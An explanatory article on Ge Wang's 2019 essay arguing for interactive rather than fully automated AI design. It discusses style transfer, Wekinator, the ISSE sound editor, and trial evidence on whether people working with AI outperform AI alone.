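# Ge Wang's Essay "Humans in the Loop: The Design of Interactive AI Systems" (2019)

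## Ge Wang and the essay's case against full automation

*Humans in the Loop: The Design of Interactive AI Systems* is a short essay by Ge Wang, a professor of music and computer science at Stanford University, on how much of a task an AI system should take over. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published it on October 20, 2019. Wang argues that designers should often build AI as a tool that people steer, because full automation takes away their control over the result and, in activities such as music, much of the reason for taking part. The essay offers examples and design principles but no measurements, and few later writers have discussed it directly.

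### Wang's background

Before he argued against full automation, Wang planned to build the world's most advanced machine for composing music automatically. Wang (2025) recalls in *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* that he had this plan when he drove to Princeton in the late summer of 2001 to start a doctorate in computer science. On the way, he stopped at a house party in Washington, D.C., and told the guitarist of a cover band about it. The guitarist asked what the point was, and Wang had no answer. He spent graduate school working on a programming language instead.

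That language, ChucK, first appeared in 2003. Musicians use it to write programs that generate sound with very exact timing, and they can add or rewrite code while the music plays. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *The ChucK Audio Programming Language* (2008), Wang praises the computer's potential for automation but says it helps only so far as people can tell the machine what to do and how.

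Wang's later projects also give people something to play. Ocarina, a 2008 iPhone app, turns the phone into a small wind instrument. The player blows into the microphone and changes the note with their fingers. That same year, Wang founded the Stanford Laptop Orchestra with students and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Computer Research in Music and Acoustics. The ensemble has more than 20 laptops, with players and custom speakers, according to the Stanford Department of Music's *Stanford Laptop Orchestra (SLOrk)*. Its members write ChucK programs that turn a tap on the keys or a finger on the trackpad into sound. Wang told Stanford Magazine, in *Play It Again, Hal*, that the computer is more a platform for making instruments than an instrument itself. In *Artful Design* (2018), a book in the form of a photo comic, he describes his general view of how people shape technology and how it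 shapes them.

HAI was new when the essay came out. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy had launched it on March 18, 2019, and their founding statement, Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), commits the institute to AI that augments people's capabilities and does not replace them. This approach is usually called "human-centered AI", and it judges AI by how well it serves and strengthens people. Wang's conclusion was close to his publisher's position. He has since been an internal critic. In an interview on becoming an associate director, Stanford HAI's *Ge Wang* (2023), he wanted the institute to question the premise that people should automate whatever they can.

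### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

In machine learning, the human in the loop is often someone who labels data, such as a worker who marks thousands of photographs as showing a cat or no cat so that a model can learn from the labels. In debates about oversight, the phrase usually means a person who approves decisions, such as an official who must sign off before a lender can refuse a loan on a system's recommendation. It can also mean a person who shapes the work as it develops, changing course at several points.

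Wang mainly means the person who shapes the work, though his usage varies a little. At one point he writes of putting people "in the decision loop", which sounds more like asking for their approval. In the 2023 interview he applies the phrase to Wekinator, a program that lets a musician train a model by example. Giving examples resembles labeling, except that the musician makes them for their own instrument, hears the effect at once and adds more where the model performs badly. Researchers call this interactive machine learning.

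### The argument in steps

A colleague in Stanford's philosophy department once asked Wang whether robot musicians would ever exist. Wang replied that they might someday, but only once somebody had worked out what it means to have robot philosophers. He admits he was partly joking, but he tells the story because people tend to ask whether or when a machine will take over a task, and seldom what that would mean. This may be excusable with manufacturing, clerical work or driving, since most of us care about cost, speed and safety and not about how the work gets done. Music is different, so Wang wants to settle first which values should guide automation.

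The essay moves between examples and principles without numbering its steps. Laid out in order, they run as follows:

1. People value some activities for the doing as well as for the result.
2. A system that automates such an activity completely supplies the result and removes the doing, and it leaves the user little control over what comes out.
3. Automation comes in degrees. A designer can divide a task into steps and decide at which of them a person acts.
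4. Human participation at well-chosen steps makes a system easier to understand, gives taste and judgment a place in it, and spares the algorithm from having to be perfect.
5. A system that includes a person need do no worse than the fully automated version, because the person can always defer to the machine. With the right kind of interaction it does better.
6. Designers should therefore ask how to build useful and meaningful participation into a system, and look for the balance that suits each case.

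Premise 1 is a claim about what people care about, which no benchmark will settle. Premises 4 and 5 are claims about how systems perform, and they would matter even to a reader who cares only about results. Premise 3 contains the design advice, which concerns granularity, Wang's word for how finely a task divides into steps at which someone can intervene. Thinking this way turns an automation problem into a problem in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers.

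### The Big Red Button

Wang calls the kind of system he opposes the Big Red Button. He defines it as one that "reliably delivers the right answers" but conceals how it arrived at them. He then lists three shortcomings that he also treats as defining, but the two definitions do not quite match, because two of the shortcomings concern control rather than concealment. These are separate issues, since a piano conceals its hammers from most players and still gives them very fine control. Wang also conflates the two when he contrasts tools, which people learn to use, with oracles, which give right answers without explaining them.

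Wang traces the button's appeal to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell. Most people can recognize a painting in the manner of Van Gogh, but hardly anyone could write down the rules for making one, which conventional programming requires. A deep neural network learns patterns from examples, through many layers of simple computing units, so nobody has to state the rules. It can therefore handle tasks that people cannot put into instructions, which Wang had identified in his thesis as the computer's limit. But the network doesn't tell its users the rules either, and they can easily stop asking for them.

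Polanyi's remark also supports Wang's remedy, though the essay doesn't develop the point. If people know more than they can tell, a written request will express only part of what they want. They have to convey the rest by other means, such as moving a slider or choosing between two versions.

Wang takes his examples from style transfer, a neural-network technique that renders one image in the visual style of another. He applies the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph of a cat to show how well the technique captures style. He then applies the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* to a couple's vacation snapshot. The couple are still smiling, in front of what now looks like a river of lava. The network has transferred Munch's colors and brushwork but not the dread that makes the painting worth looking at.

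As a point about meaning this is fair, but it gives little support to the case against push-button systems. A person chose to pair *The Scream* with a honeymoon. A skilled painter who accepted the same commission would have produced something just as silly, and a slider that turned the Munch down to 40% would not have put the dread back. Only the question of control separates a button from a tool, and there Wang makes two complaints that can be checked. To improve the output of a Big Red Button, he writes, one has to start over with different input or else go back and modify the system. And the user has little say over the result: suppose you wanted to set how much of *The Starry Night* goes into the cat photo, or to mix several styles in different balances? (His third complaint, that such systems ignore the value of the process, is premise 1 again.)

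### What the style transfer algorithm allows

The technique comes from *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), whom the essay credits. They used a network that other researchers had trained to recognize objects in photographs. Each layer is a bank of filters that respond to features of the image. Low layers preserve almost the exact pixels, while high layers preserve the objects and their arrangement but lose the detail.

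The method runs the photograph through this network and records the responses in one high layer, which stand for its content. It then runs the painting through and records, in five layers, how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over the whole picture. This table, the Gram matrix, keeps colors and textures and discards where things are, so it can stand for style. Next comes an image of random noise. Its content error is the sum of squared differences between its filter responses and the photograph's, and its style error is the corresponding sum for its Gram matrices and the painting's. The algorithm adds them up:

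total error = α × content error + β × style error

It works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the total, and repeats. After hundreds of rounds, the noise has turned into the photograph in the borrowed style.

The two weights, α and β, answer Wang's question about the cat. Raise β relative to α and the result approaches a sheet of Van Gogh texture with hardly any cat in it; lower it and the cat comes back while the brushwork fades. Gatys and colleagues printed a grid of pictures showing this, and wrote that the user can "smoothly regulate" the emphasis. Their own demonstrations included *The Starry Night* and *The Scream*, both with α set to a thousandth of β. (The two errors are on different scales, so the ratio means little by itself. What matters is how the picture changes as it moves.)

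The control disappeared when researchers made the method fast. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016) trained a second network to produce the stylized picture in a single pass, about a thousand times faster. But each style needed its own network, and the weights on content and style could be set only during training. Anyone who wanted half as much of Van Gogh's style would have had to train another network, which is almost exactly Wang's complaint. Li is Fei-Fei Li, who later co-founded HAI.

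Other researchers had largely solved this problem before Wang wrote in October 2019, and both of the controls he found missing were already available to the public, one of them for three years. Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016), in *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style*, built one network that held 32 styles. About 3,000 of its 1.6 million parameters were specific to any one style, and the styles shared the rest. To blend two paintings, a user takes a weighted average of their style-specific parameters. Google's Magenta project released this as a public web page, *Multistyle Pastiche Generator* (2016), with sliders that mixed three styles over a photograph of a dog. By December 2018, Nakano (2018) had a version running in an ordinary web browser that accepted any painting and let the user set the strength of the effect.

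The complaint about control therefore applies to some packaged products but not to the algorithm. Someone who uploads two pictures to a website and gets back a third never learns that α and β exist. This weakens Wang's description of the technology more than his argument, since premise 3 says that designers choose where a person can act, and here the same algorithm was released both with and without control over α and β. *Magenta and deeplearn.js* (2017) had already argued that music-generating models and their interfaces must expose expressive controls if they are to help musicians.

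Still, a single dial controls only one of the several things a user might mean by "how much Van Gogh." In a follow-up, *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016), Gatys, Ecker and colleagues conceded that the parameters defining style interact in such complex ways that their visual effect is hard to predict. The original method sometimes painted ground textures into the sky. They divided the control into parts that match what people see. The user can mask the sky and the ground and give each its own style, keep the photograph's colors, or combine the fine brushstrokes of one painting with the large shapes of another. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) found a similar limit when repainting a photograph of a cat, where turning the style weight down did not give the same picture as transferring only part of the style.

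Wang's other complaint, about starting over, depends a good deal on speed. In the fast versions, every adjustment does mean rerunning the whole network, but by Nakano's figures a full run took about three seconds before he compressed the networks and about one second afterwards. A user who moves a slider and sees a new picture a second later is starting over only in a technical sense. The slower original method can start from an existing picture instead of noise, so a user can continue from an earlier result with new weights.

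### Are today's generators Big Red Buttons?

Few people now encounter AI images through style transfer; most type a description and get a finished picture or song from a generator. Since 2025, Wang has mainly criticized these prompt-based systems, particularly the music service Suno. He compares using them to playing a hard video game by handing someone else the controller and calling out general suggestions from the couch.

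A person who types one prompt and keeps the first result has clearly pressed a Big Red Button. Repeated prompting is harder to classify. Taken literally, a revised prompt is "different input", and submitting it means starting over in the way Wang describes. In *AI art is art*, a reply to Wang in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) thinks this understates what people do with the systems. He gives the example of a group of undergraduates who used ChatGPT to try to capture the aesthetic of a Japanese tea house. They chose the tradition and the reference images, rejected some outputs and picked a final one to defend, and Gupta considers those choices to be the work.

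They are real choices, and they give the students control over which picture they keep, but much less over how any one picture comes out. Polanyi's remark applies to the prompt itself, which can convey only what its writer can put into words. The US Copyright Office also distinguishes asking for a picture from shaping one, though its test concerns authorship rather than good design. According to Gupta, the Office holds that a person can claim copyright in AI output only where a human author has contributed enough of the expression, and that prompts alone do not suffice.

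Wang's first complaint no longer applies when a generator lets its user mark one hand in a picture, or one verse of a song, and regenerate only that part, because the user can then improve the output without starting over. His second complaint then depends on how much precision the user needs. *A medium that thinks*, an essay on generative images, calls the lack of full control a "fundamental challenge" for work such as book covers and product advertisements, where the exact size and position of every element count, but grants that plenty of other creative work can do without such precision. The same generator may therefore be a button for a book cover designer but a good tool for someone who wants a mood or a starting point.

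Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau ran an experiment in which AI systems made images without human intervention. The systems generated an image, described it, generated a new image from the description, and repeated the process. According to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), the results converged on bland stock pictures, although the systems received no new data or training. The article acknowledges that hardly anyone uses a generator this way, but takes the drift as a sign of what the systems tend to produce by default. If that is right, a user who wants anything less generic has to keep steering the system away from those defaults.

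## Three designs that keep a person involved: a slider, a trainable instrument and a sound editor

Wang's alternative to the Big Red Button treats automation as "the selective inclusion of human participation", whereas most people take it to mean removing people from a task. Under Wang's definition, anyone automating a job first has to decide where a person should still act, so building a smarter system becomes a question of interaction design. That decision also affects the algorithm, because a better interface will not make a model interactive if the model cannot take corrections.

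He offers four principles, the last of them from his book *Artful Design*:

1. Value human agency. The system should draw on people's preferences, taste and judgment.
2. Granularity is a virtue. Break up the task so that a person can act partway through.
3. Interfaces should extend us. Build tools that people can learn to use.
4. Every situation has its own balance between automation and interaction, and the designer has to find it.

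Wang doesn't match his principles to the examples, but they pair up fairly easily. The legal slider illustrates agency, since the reader's preference decides the result. Wekinator illustrates the third principle, because players get better at using it. The sound editor ISSE illustrates granularity most clearly, since a user can step in after every attempt and at any spot in the recording. The fourth principle becomes clear only when the three designs are compared, because they require anything from a nudge of a slider to half an hour of careful painting.

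### The jargon slider

A student in Wang's course *Design that Understands Us* proposed a tool that rewrites legal documents in everyday language. Its one control is a slider for the amount of jargon. At one end the reader gets the original text, and at the other a very colloquial version. Wang thinks this slider makes the difference between a Big Red Button and a tool, because readers can experiment with it, compare the same document at several settings and pick the one that suits them. (He also likes the idea of running it in reverse, to make ordinary writing look like a legal document.)

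A single slider may well be enough for some readers. A tenant who finds the plain version of a lease too vague can move the slider back toward the original until the missing detail reappears, or all the way back to check the paraphrase against the original text. But the slider can't keep the deposit clause word for word while putting everything else in plain English, and if the system garbles that clause, the tenant can't correct it.

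The weights in style transfer are limited in the same way, because the designer has decided in advance which one thing can vary. The slider proposal also falls somewhat short of Wang's own second principle, since it adjusts the whole task at once instead of breaking it up. Letting readers set the level clause by clause would follow the principle more closely. The essay only proposes the slider and reports no trial of whether people understand their contracts better with it.

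### Wekinator

Wekinator lets its user correct the machine. Its creator, Rebecca Fiebrink, studied at Princeton under Perry Cook, also Wang's doctoral adviser. In her thesis, *Real-time Human Interaction with Supervised Learning Algorithms for Music Composition and Performance* (2011), she asked how to make machine learning more usable for the people who apply it.

The player chooses an input, such as a webcam or a game controller, and a sound with adjustable settings. They record a few pairs, each matching a gesture with the sound it should make. A small neural network trains on these pairs and learns to produce a sound for every gesture in between. The player then plays the instrument, and wherever they don't like the result, they record another pair and train the network again.

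An invented instrument has one input, the height of a hand from 0 to 1, and one output, pitch. The player records height 0 with 200 Hz and height 1 with 400 Hz. After training, the network produces about 300 Hz at height 0.5. The player wants 250 Hz there, so they add that pair and retrain, and the new curve passes close to all three points. Retraining also changes nearby notes. At height 0.25, the pitch drops from about 250 Hz to roughly 220 Hz, depending on how the curve bends. By adding one example, the player has spread the low notes over more of the hand's range without writing a formula.

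Wang stresses how little machinery this takes. Wekinator "only" uses a single-layer network, he writes, because people do the rest. (He presumably means one layer between input and output. Without it the network could draw only a straight line, and the three points above do not lie on one.)

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) summarizes two studies by Fiebrink, Cook and Dan Trueman. In the first, the researchers observed students using Wekinator in a course that combined music and computer science. While training their instruments, the students learned to spot noise in their own examples and to give clearer ones. Some also changed their goals after hearing what the model could do. In the follow-up study, a professional cellist was trying to train a model to recognize her gestures and found that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

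Observing one class and one musician shows that users learn from the exchange with Wekinator, which supports Wang's idea of a tool. It cannot show that Wekinator leads to better instruments than programming by hand. Amershi and colleagues attribute the learning to the short cycle, in which the model changes at once and by a small amount, so users can see the effect of what they did and adjust. It is less clear how to interpret the students' changes of goal. A musician may find a better idea in the model's mistakes, or may simply give up on the original idea, in which case the tool has steered the musician. Fiebrink takes the hopeful view in a book chapter, arguing that machine learning can make instrument design more playful and physical, and that this process shapes the maker as well as the instrument.

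Performers can also use the program to analyze their playing. According to a talk announcement from Louisiana State University, Fiebrink and the cellist Margaret Schedel trained models to label Schedel's bowing gestures during live performance.

Wang was still teaching with Wekinator in 2023, when he told Stanford HAI about his course Music and AI. He uses it partly to counter what he calls "AI FOMO", the worry among music students that they should have taken deep learning classes, and among computer science students that their research will be obsolete before they finish it. One master's student who worked in AI wrote afterwards that it was remarkable how different the class's projects were, even though everyone had used the same tool.

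### How ISSE separates sounds

Wang's claim that human involvement improves performance rests mostly on his third example, ISSE, the Interactive Source Separation Editor, because its results can be scored. Source separation means splitting a mixed recording into its parts, and when the original parts exist, the results can be compared with them. A plain-language lease or a new instrument has no correct answer to compare against. Nicholas Bryan developed ISSE, a free program, for his doctorate under Wang, and presented it with Wang and Gautham Mysore of Adobe Research at the 2014 CHI conference on human-computer interaction.

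ISSE first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time running across and frequency running upward. To make it, ISSE cuts the sound into short slices and measures how much energy each slice contains at each frequency. A held note shows up as a stack of horizontal lines, and a drum hit as a vertical smear.

Bryan (2014), in *Interactive Sound Source Separation*, then factors this picture into two smaller tables:

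V ≈ W × H

V is the spectrogram. Each column of W holds a typical spectrum, such as one piano note with its overtones, and the matching row of H records how strong that spectrum is at each moment. Neither table may contain negative numbers. The program starts with random values and adjusts both tables until their product resembles the spectrogram.

To separate a voice from a guitar, the program assigns some of the spectra to the voice and the rest to the guitar, then divides the energy in each cell of the picture in proportion. If the voice's spectra add up to 6 in a cell and the guitar's to 4, the voice gets 60% of the energy there. But the factoring doesn't determine which spectra belong to which source, so without further information the program may well split the voice between the two.

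The user supplies that information by painting roughly over the regions where they recognize one source or the other, using a different color for each. A more opaque stroke counts as a stronger hint. The program converts each stroke into a penalty λ on one source and multiplies that source's amount in the cell by e^(−λ) before dividing the energy. A penalty of about 1.39 cuts the guitar's amount from 4 to 1, so the voice's share rises to 6/7, or about 86%. The program then re-estimates all the spectra using the new shares. Because those spectra also account for the rest of the recording, one stroke can change the separation everywhere. In a recording of a phone ringing over speech, Bryan marked one overtone of one ring, and the separation of the two sounds improved markedly.

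The user listens to the result, paints over whatever is still wrong, and the program runs again. Bryan had to change the algorithm to allow this. The usual ways of adding prior knowledge change what a source's spectra look like or when they sound, but a brushstroke applies to one source at a particular frequency and time, so he applied the hint at the step where the program divides up each cell. This illustrates Wang's reframing, because Bryan first decided what the user would do and then worked out an algorithm that could respond to it.

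### How well ISSE performed

Bryan's main measure is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), which compares the energy of the true source with the energy of all the errors in the estimate. At 10 decibels (dB), the true source has ten times the energy of the errors, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times. Two related measures track how much of the other source remains and how many artifacts the program introduced.

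He tested five mixtures with and without hints. He also varied whether the program could first train on the isolated recordings that made up the mixture, an advantage that users rarely have. The scores are SDR in dB:

| Mixture | No training, no hints | No training, hints | Training, no hints | Training and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and speech | −0.6 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Drums and bass | 0.2 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
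| Orchestra and cough | −2.1 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Piano and a wrong note | 1.1 | 23.1 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Siren and speech | −4.2 | 24.2 | 18.9 | 23.8 |

The gain from the first column to the second overstates the practical benefit, because Bryan says nobody would use the unaided method. The more telling result is that hints alone beat training alone in every row. Hints helped most when the program had no training, and added only 1.2 to 4.9 dB once it had trained.

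Wang writes that the tool "outperformed its fully automated rivals". In one of Bryan's tests, he extracted the vocals from four rock and pop songs over thirty minutes, averaging 9.0 dB against 7.3 and 5.2 for two competitors. This test does not bear on Wang's claim, because both competitors also relied on guidance from a user. The only automatic method was the unaided baseline, at about 0.2 dB.

Better evidence comes from a 2013 evaluation campaign that compared fifteen algorithms on professionally produced music. Bryan entered ISSE in 24 separation tasks. It had the best SDR in 16 of them, while the next most successful algorithm had the best in 4. ISSE's average was 2.6 dB above the runner-up's. On vocals it came first in six of seven cases, and Bryan adds in *ISSE*, a set of slides on the project, that it beat algorithms designed specifically for vocals. On drums and on bass it came first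 in only two of five. Entrants could choose which recordings to submit, so some comparisons are uneven, but on the whole Wang's sentence was fair for its time.

Bryan also tested ten people who had never used ISSE. They watched a five-minute video and then had ten minutes for each of five mixtures. In four of the five tasks, their average beat the unaided baseline by more than 5 dB, and occasionally one of them beat Bryan, who had spent hundreds of hours with the system. But they came from the mailing list of Stanford's computer music center, and on average they had about twelve years of musical training and about four years' experience of reading spectrograms. The study also compared them with a baseline that nobody would use, so it doesn't show whether a beginner with ISSE could beat a good automatic separator.

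Bryan reports that difficult mixtures commonly took hundreds or even thousands of runs. He also writes that ISSE achieves "zero separation" without a user. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, made by both him and Wang, that an interactive system can do no worse than an automatic one. The argument works only if there is a good automatic method to fall back on, and in 2014 ISSE did not include one.

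### Source separation since 2014

Good automatic methods now exist. They have learned what voices and drums sound like from other songs, so they do not need isolated recordings of the song they are separating. ISSE lacked this knowledge, and its users made up for it by hand. *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026) describes how one such network, Band-Split RNN, trains on 86 songs from a public collection of 150, each with separate tracks for vocals, bass, drums and everything else. The training procedure overlays random three-second snippets from different songs, so a singer from one song may be combined with the drums of another. Researchers call the result "cacophony", but training on it improves the separation.

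In 2019, five years after Bryan's thesis, Wang still described professional tools as imperfect despite decades of work. Demucs, one of the networks that have since improved them, was introduced that year. In listening tests reported in *SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025), listeners gave a later version of Demucs a score of 4.26 out of 5 for separating vocals, drums and bass from studio recordings. *Real-Time Music Source Separation on a Low-Power Audio DSP* (2026) shows that four-part separation can run live on a low-power audio chip.

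ISSE's old scores can't be compared directly with the new ones, because the songs and the formulas differ. Bryan averaged 9.0 dB with ISSE and the 2026 chip scored 6.3 dB on vocals, but that doesn't show that the human did better. Under another common version of SDR, the chip's vocal score drops to 5.1 dB with no change in the sound. *Beyond SDR* (2026) adds measures that matter for studying rhythm, such as whether the notes in a separated track still begin within 50 milliseconds of where they should. Shi and colleagues did not test ISSE, so how an expert using it would now compare with Demucs is a matter of judgment. Few people seem likely to take half an hour to separate ordinary vocals, drums and bass by hand when they can do it this well by pressing a button.

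Guided separation has improved too. SAM Audio, which Shi and colleagues built at Meta, extracts any sound the user describes in a few words. The user can also mark when the sound occurs or click on its source in a video. On the same studio recordings, listeners rated it 4.45, a little above Demucs and above the best commercial separator, which scored 4.28. This is weak evidence that human help improves separation, because the user contributes only a word such as "drums", which is hardly more than choosing a track from a menu. SAM Audio's lead may come more from its training data, which includes about a million hours of recordings.

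A fairer test compares SAM Audio with itself. When people described a sound and also marked when it occurred, the score rose from 3.32 to 4.04 for sound effects and from 3.63 to 4.22 for picking out one speaker. For instruments in everyday recordings, it rose only from 3.78 to 3.88. Marking times without a description scored only 2.20 for those instruments, since several usually play at once. So a little human help in the right place still improves the result, much as Wang says.

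But Shi and colleagues also used a second model to predict the times from the user's words. In a separate listening test, the predicted times raised the score for sound effects from 3.36 to 3.89 and for speakers from 3.62 to 4.01, most of the gain that human marking had given. SAM Audio now does this by default. Bryan had suggested in 2014 that future work might "just replace the user" by computing the annotations automatically.

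Wang's example is therefore out of date as evidence that a person with a brush beats full automation. In the essay he called humans "still the reigning champions" at picking instruments out of a mix. But according to Zewe's *Making machines that can listen* (2026), the MIT professor Paris Smaragdis, whose earlier research ISSE builds on, is working toward machines that hear better than people do.

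Even a program that could separate any sound perfectly would still need to know which sound its user wants. Demucs offers a fixed list of parts, which doesn't include a cough in an orchestral recording. If two men are talking in a video, the words "male speech" fit both, so someone has to click on one of them. In *User-Guided Generative Source Separation* (2025), the user hums the part they want. A conference reviewer agreed that this guidance improved the results but pointed out that the method assumes the humming is closely aligned in time with the target. In all these cases the person specifies the goal, and the program increasingly does the rest of the separation alone. ISSE's users specified the goal and also helped with the separation. They could point to a patch of guitar left in the vocal track and have the program try again. SAM Audio's users can change the words, the times or the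 selected region and rerun it, which takes about seven seconds of computing for every ten seconds of sound, but they cannot paint a correction onto the result.

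## Does a person in the loop make a system better?

Wang claims that keeping a person involved has four practical benefits: transparency, better use of human judgment, less need for a perfect algorithm and, often, a more powerful system. The claim about power is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare scores. It is also where Wang makes the essay's boldest claim, that a hybrid system "can do no worse than fully automated systems", since the person can always defer to the machine.

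### The hidden premise

The argument has two stated premises and needs a third:

1. The person can accept the machine's answer whenever they choose.
2. A person who always accepts it does exactly as well as the machine alone.
3. (Unstated) When people override the machine, they improve the result on balance.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that the pair could match the machine. Whether it does depends on people knowing when to defer.

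Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews the answers and reverses 20 of them, 15 that were right and 5 that were wrong. The changes introduce 15 errors and correct 5, so the number of right answers falls from 90 to 80.

Overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden answers were wrong, and this gets harder as the machine improves. The AI in the example made 10 mistakes, so someone who overrides 20 answers must catch every mistake just to leave the accuracy unchanged. Someone who picked answers at random would find a mistake one time in ten. A person who always goes with their own opinion ends up with their own accuracy, however good the machine is.

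### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. This gave 370 comparisons, each expressed as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

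On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. That second comparison is a stricter test than Wang's sentence calls for, because sometimes the person was the better one. His sentence concerns the experiments in which the AI was better alone, and there the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Where people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46.

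One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. That was four points below the AI alone, because they overruled its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They did not test this, but it would explain why premise 3 held for identifying birds and failed for spotting fake reviews.

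Much of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classifies or predicts. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall rests on only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for and read the papers, with small checks by the researchers, so some individual figures may be wrong, but the overall pattern is the same as in the earlier experiments.

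Both analyses support Wang's claim that hybrid systems often beat fully manual ones, but contradict the claim that they never do worse than fully automated ones.

### Doctors with chatbots

Medical trials show in more detail how people fail to defer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Another Stanford-led trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, asked 92 doctors about treatment and testing, where there is often no single right answer.

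In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) redesigned the interaction so that their version of GPT-4 assessed the case, compared its assessment with the doctor's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians fixed suggestions from the newer GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three cases of joint and immune disease and let half the students use ChatGPT.

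The scores below are percentages. The scoring differs between trials, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Trial | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 82 or 85 | 87 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |
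| Roemer and colleagues | 32.4 | 77.5 | 71.6 |

The 92% in the top row is less damaging to Wang than it looks. The researchers had refined the prompt that GPT-4 received when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own. The doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92%, in which case they could not have deferred to them, so premise 1 may have failed as well as premise 3. The scoring also gave points for writing out the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* that doctors who feel they have the diagnosis may not bother to explain it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that nobody tested the proposed explanations.

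Everett and colleagues used the same type of case and removed much of the prompting problem by having doctors paste the case into a system that already had its instructions. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%. Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone. This is good evidence for Wang's point about "the right kind of human interaction", because a better-designed exchange closed most of the gap, though it did not help the doctors outperform the AI.

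In the treatment trial, doctors with GPT-4 also scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. The difference was 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That is too small to support the claim in KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues* that the trial is a case in which humans "degrade the loop".

The kidney trial tests premise 3 most directly, because the clinicians answered each case before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. They lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 178 answers the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The clinicians corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

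The students got more diagnoses right than ChatGPT did. Thirty-four students diagnosed three cases each, which gave 102 answers. ChatGPT was right in 73 of these and the students in 79. The students rejected 8 of ChatGPT's right diagnoses and got those cases wrong, so they must have found the right diagnosis in 14 cases where ChatGPT missed it (73 − 8 + 14 = 79).

Much of this came from one patient, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT usually diagnosed the juvenile form of the disease. Two students asked it about the age limit for that diagnosis and kept their own correct answer, which is the kind of interaction Wang has in mind. But others deferred to ChatGPT, and the share of students with the right diagnosis fell from about 74% before consulting it to 53% afterwards. That was still better than ChatGPT's own result on this case. With three cases and a lead of six answers,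 the trial shows that a person and an AI together can do better than either alone, but not that they usually will.

### When the user's taste is the standard

Wang has a good reply to much of this evidence. He says hybrid systems "often" do better, and only with the right kind of interaction. His examples are mostly creative tools, and he values agency separately from accuracy. These qualifications defend his claim that people can improve a system, but not his unqualified claim that they can't make it worse.

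That claim holds up much better when the user's own preference decides what counts as a good result. If a musician using Wekinator dislikes the sound of a gesture and changes it, there is no answer key to show that the change was a mistake. They may regret it later, but they are still the best judge of what they want, so premise 3 is close to true. The jargon slider is a mixed case, because a tenant is the authority on how plainly a lease should read but not on whether the plain version states the deposit correctly.

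Wang's claim about human judgment is strongest when the judgment is about the user's own preferences. He says a system's value lies partly in people's preferences and agency, and a system that leaves its user out has to guess those preferences. The claim is weaker for judgments about facts, since a kidney specialist's opinion adds nothing when GPT-5 is right and the specialist is wrong.

The evidence on creative work weakly supports Wang's view. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI performed 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. They performed 0.19 better on creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, and it was based on only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro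 and colleagues think creation tasks may suit collaboration because they require both ideas, which people may be better at supplying, and a lot of routine filling in, which AI can do at least as well.

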